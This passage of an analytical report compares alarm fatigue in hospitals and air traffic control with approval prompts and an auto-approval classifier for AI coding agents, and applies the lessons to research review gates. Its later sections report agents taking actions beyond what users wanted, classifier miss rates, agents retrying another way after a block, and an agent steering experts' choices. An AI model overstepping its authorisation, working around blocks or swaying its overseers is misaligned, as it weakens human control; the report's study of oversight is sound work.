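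Ancker and colleagues cite evidence linking some overrides to medication errors and deaths. In their data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. If at least 2% of those warnings called for a different prescription, clinicians must have overridden at least half of the important ones. Some clinicians may have dealt with the risk in another way, such as by monitoring the patient, which the acceptance rate would not capture.

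### Overload or repetition?

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts: overload, in which people have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The records included 326,203 drug warnings and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

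With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30%. It fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference to acceptance.

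If the first relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, so the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit.

But the analysis compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition, since a declined reminder may well reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit simple overload.

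To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders for at least six months each and found no steady decline. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may therefore become desensitised to some alerts and not others, but six reminders are too few to show which.

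Recent reviews have not settled whether drug warnings help patients overall. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and write that poor acceptance limits the alerts' effectiveness. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for controlled studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect on patients as unproven. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) write in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. A study that reports alarm fatigue may have measured slow responses, frequent overrides or how tired nurses said they felt.

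### What happens when hospitals remove alarms

A hospital can cut many alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, adding a delay before they sound, or turning off some types. Few studies have measured whether staff then miss more emergencies.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies published between 2021 and 2025. In one, a children's unit widened its alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15%, which reduced needless alarms by up to 43%, apparently without harming patients. Another study fitted the limits to individual patients, and the total number of alarms rose. Most of the nine were improvement projects or observational studies, and they rarely measured patient outcomes. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

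In tests on old recordings, delaying alarms can remove most of them, but it can also postpone alarms for life-threatening episodes. Drew and colleagues had 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms because those episodes ended within ten seconds, and a 30-second delay would have removed 93%. The remaining 12 episodes were all life-threatening, and in each the patient would have gone 30 seconds without an alarm, which Drew and colleagues considered too long.

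A short alarm may still be useful, because it may have stopped after a nurse helped the patient. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study in a Kenyan neonatal unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A longer delay before sounding would have silenced most of them. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records did not show whether someone had adjusted the baby's oxygen.

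Silencing a whole type of alarm is easiest to defend when the alarm's meaning is well understood. Under treatment guidelines, accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment in hospital, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it at the San Francisco hospital accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The hospital switched these alarms to silent messages and expected the change to remove more than 4,000 sounds a month.

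Emergencies are so rare that a hospital could easily fail to notice a rise in missed emergencies. If it changed its alarm settings and then caught all 12 life-threatening episodes in a month, it could still be missing up to 22% of them in the long run, by the formula used earlier for BioFirewall's 288 plans. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 1%, it would need 299 episodes without a miss, which would take about two years at the San Francisco rate. It would need even longer in practice, because the 12 episodes came from only six patients and were not independent.

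Override rates are a poor substitute for counting misses. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the rate fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. That can happen even if doctors pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. If they override 900 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those 900, the rate falls from 90% to 80%. The number of important alerts that doctors act on would be a better measure.

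Leaving the alarms alone can also be risky. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies on alerts from wearable monitors reported mainly negative effects, and that in some cases staff had deliberately switched alarms off. A planned reduction at least lets a hospital choose which alarms to remove. However, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found little direct evidence on whether the benefits last or how well staff continue to watch their patients.

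### Controllers who act before the alert

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study 497 of these alerts at five control centres, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that the extra unanswered alerts were true. These controllers also did not respond to true alerts more slowly or let aircraft get too close more often.

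Air traffic controllers have usually noticed a conflict before the alert appears, because they watch the traffic on radar throughout. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied 607 conflict alerts for the FAA, using computer records and voice recordings. When controllers responded to a conflict, for example by changing an aircraft's course, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts, and none of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error. About a third of alerts were so short that the controller must have solved the problem beforehand or it had resolved itself.

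Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, while Wickens and colleagues call 47% false. The higher figure includes alerts that were correct under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. Both studies covered five of these centres, and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis, so the two may share data and should not count as independent confirmations.

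The absence of a cry-wolf effect is weaker evidence than it may seem. A comparison of five centres could easily miss a moderate effect, and the FAA had commissioned the earlier study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Only about 263 of the 497 alerts were true, or roughly half. In the chemical plant experiments, students whose alarms were true that often usually checked them if they could, so students might have behaved much like the controllers.

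A system with far more false alerts might give a different result. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. It warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts, especially when several types of alarm sound the same. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to true ones.

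### Which setting does a research gate resemble?

The settings differ in what people know besides the alarm, how quickly they must act, how much effort a check takes, and whether they find out when they were wrong.

| Person | Other evidence | Time pressure | Cost of checking | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student in the chemical plant experiments | None, or a display to open | Moderate | 8 to 14 seconds, where possible | Immediate during practice |
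| Nurse outside the room | Knowledge of the patient | High in an emergency | Leaving other work and walking to the room | Often quick if the patient gets worse |
| Doctor prescribing a drug | Patient's history | Length of a visit | Reading the warning and the record | Often slow or absent |
| Air traffic controller | Live radar | High | Very low | Quick if aircraft get too close |
| Reviewer at a research gate | Depends on the gate | Low for a paper, high for running equipment | Seconds to weeks | Late for misses, rare for false positives |

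These differences help explain why a high share of false alarms did more visible harm in some laboratory experiments than at the control centres. A student who has only the alarm can't tell true alarms from false ones, whereas a controller who can see both aircraft can ignore the false alerts and still act on the true ones. Nurses fall in between, because they know the patient and the type of alarm but can't see what is happening until they reach the room.

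An operator watching live readings from a robotic laboratory has much in common with an air traffic controller, and may notice that a reaction is overheating before the gate flags it. Someone reviewing flagged numbers in a paper has less time pressure than a nurse or a controller. But if checking a flag means rerunning an experiment, it may take weeks, and the reviewer will be much more tempted to accept or dismiss the flag without checking.

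A biosecurity reviewer who sees only the text of a request is more like a nurse outside the patient's room than an air traffic controller. Contacting the requester's laboratory takes time, as walking to the bedside does, and the answer may still leave the purpose of the request uncertain. The controllers' good record of responding to alarms therefore gives little reason to expect that this reviewer will keep responding well to a gate with many false positives.

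Compared with air traffic control, a research gate is weakest on feedback. If a controller overlooks a real conflict, the radar soon shows it. A reviewer who releases a bad result may not find out for months, and one who upholds a mistaken block may never find out. A laboratory could provide some of this feedback by adding items of known status to the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they got wrong.

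Controllers also watch the many aircraft that never trigger an alert. A reviewer who sees only flagged projects doesn't see what normal work looks like, and may find it harder to recognise when a flag is wrong. Reviewing a few unflagged projects each week would help, though it would leave less time for the flagged ones.

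## Approval prompts for AI agents

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they act. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. The user reads a short prompt and approves or refuses the action.

An approval prompt that appears before nearly every command flags safe and dangerous commands alike and leaves the user to tell them apart. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false positives, and the prompt doesn't help the user identify the dangerous one. The two-threshold rule would let the safest commands run without review, whereas prompting for everything sets the lower threshold at zero, so every command needs review.

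### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

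Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
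|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The gain was small because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

### Approving by habit and switching prompts off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively. The 97% alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,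 points out that repeated approval is not evidence of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals are careless. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported careless approval more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

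Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed them or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything.

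Excessive prompting can lead users to turn off approval prompts altogether, which removes the check on dangerous commands. After approving dozens of harmless commands, a user has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and can turn the prompts off with one click. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts, and users in the rest stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, users would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

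*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make a command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often bypassing prompts leads to damage, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

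Some users who turn off the prompts may still be watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be supervising the work as a whole instead of checking each command.

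### How much weight can the 13.6% bear?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The company benefits if customers let agents run longer without interruption. Its own staff also use the classifier by default, which suggests the company believes the result, but no independent group has repeated the experiment yet.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might well have been more careful if a destructive command had threatened files they cared about. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

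The fall from 17% to 5% could have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Testers may also have learned from earlier prompts that refusing was rarely necessary, and so taken later ones less seriously.

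People caught far more bad actions in two other experiments, where such actions were more common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The table shows the results for ordinary prompts.

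| Experiment | Bad actions among those reviewed | Bad actions stopped | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

This pattern resembles the response-rate matching seen in students. But the experiments also differed in who took part and how obvious the bad actions were, so they cannot show that rarity caused the low rate in Anthropic's test. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in everyday use, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

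A better prompt can also help. In another version, Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers the user's original instructions, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would do combined with earlier steps. Reviewers stopped 76% of bad actions, up from 45%, and 14% of sound ones, up from 8%. Under the normal model, *d′* increased from about 1.3 to 1.8, so reviewers were both better at telling good requests from bad ones and more cautious. Each version had only 20 reviewers, so these figures are rough.

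The 13.6% therefore describes ordinary prompts and is not a limit on what human review can achieve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them. They recommend adding deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers and training them to notice fatigue. But careful review takes time. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fuller prompt and 16 with the ordinary one, so 200 decisions with the fuller prompt would take nearly two hours.

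### The classifier that replaced the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check for most actions other than reading files and editing them inside the project, which need no review. The first stage gives a quick verdict and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to allow an action.

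The published false positive rate is 0.4%, which Anthropic measured in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cleared most of those, but it also cleared some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

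The 0.4% and the 89% come from different tests, and Anthropic changed the classifier between them. The August results do not include the number of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, so these results alone do not show that the classifier is the better gate.

With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Usually the agent only has to retry, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

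At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if a typical session had about 26 reviewed actions, false positives alone would produce the same figure.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

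An independent test found much higher error rates when users' requests were vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 software tasks, such as deleting old files without being told whose. Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%) and allowed 13 of 24 unauthorised ones (54%). On a different set of tasks, it blocked about 12% of authorised actions.

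Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the actions from the vague tasks, with and without a sentence stating what the user had authorised. The sentence cut false blocks from 42% to 2% and misses from 67% to 8%. Changing a threshold could not have reduced both errors at once. The improvement is a best case, since the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, but it shows that a gate's false positive rate depends on how clearly the user describes the job.

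### When more escalation makes a system less safe

A classifier can also send doubtful actions to a person, and its developers then have to decide how many. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the work piles up. After *ℓ* reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)],

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The probability falls to 50% by the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

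A dangerous action can get through because the gate never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the gate's threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan simulated this on the 125 labelled agent actions described earlier.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
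|---|---|---|---|
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Safety is therefore highest when the gate escalates fewer than all actions. Both miss rates are high partly because the test actions were hard to judge and two-thirds of them were dangerous, but escalating everything can also reduce safety when dangerous actions are rarer. Suppose ten of 125 actions are dangerous, and a gate escalates 25 actions, including eight of the ten. By the formula, the reviewer would catch all eight. If the gate escalated all 125, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer would catch only about five.

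Turan assumed the slope and floor of the fatigue curve and did not fit them to data from real reviewers, so the result shows what would follow if people tired in this way. The formula also leaves out recovery. If a break after every 25 reviews fully restored the reviewer, the same person would catch everything, and escalating all 125 actions would be safest. Five reviewers with 25 actions each would also catch everything.

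The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's testers, whose refusal rate fell as the number of prompts rose. But the rate began at about 17%, far below the perfect start that Turan assumes, and fatigue may not have caused the fall. In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not make people more careful. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another decided on only ten because an AI model had approved the rest. Both groups saw all seven unwanted actions, and the group with fewer prompts stopped 54% of them, compared with 60% in the other group. But the decisions took only about two minutes in total, probably too little time for fatigue to matter.

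### What carries over to scientific review

A research gate that flagged nearly every result would share the main weakness of approval prompts, because its flags would no longer help a scientist decide which results to examine closely. A laboratory could have the scientist approve an experimental plan instead of each instrument command, which would mean fewer, more meaningful decisions. It could also state in advance which samples an agent may use up and which data it may discard. The software experiments make both ideas plausible, but neither has had a comparable test in a laboratory.

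A scientist reviewing a flagged result may have more time than a user reviewing an agent's command, but a fabricated measurement can look ordinary, which makes it harder to recognise than a dangerous command such as one that deletes a database.

Fatigue might also cause the opposite error. A careless user lets bad actions through because approving a prompt is the easiest response. But if a laboratory blocks flagged results until someone releases them, the easiest response is to do nothing, so a tired scientist might lose discoveries. None of these experiments tested this.

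The nearest evidence on scientific judgement is a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin). Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent, which argued for one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip, at each of several decisions. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15% of them mentioned the agent in any answer.

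Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial cannot show how often experts would overlook an error. It does suggest that a scientist's verdict on a flagged result may not be an independent check if an agent has recommended releasing or rejecting it. A laboratory could test this by randomly hiding the recommendation from some reviewers until they have recorded their own verdict.
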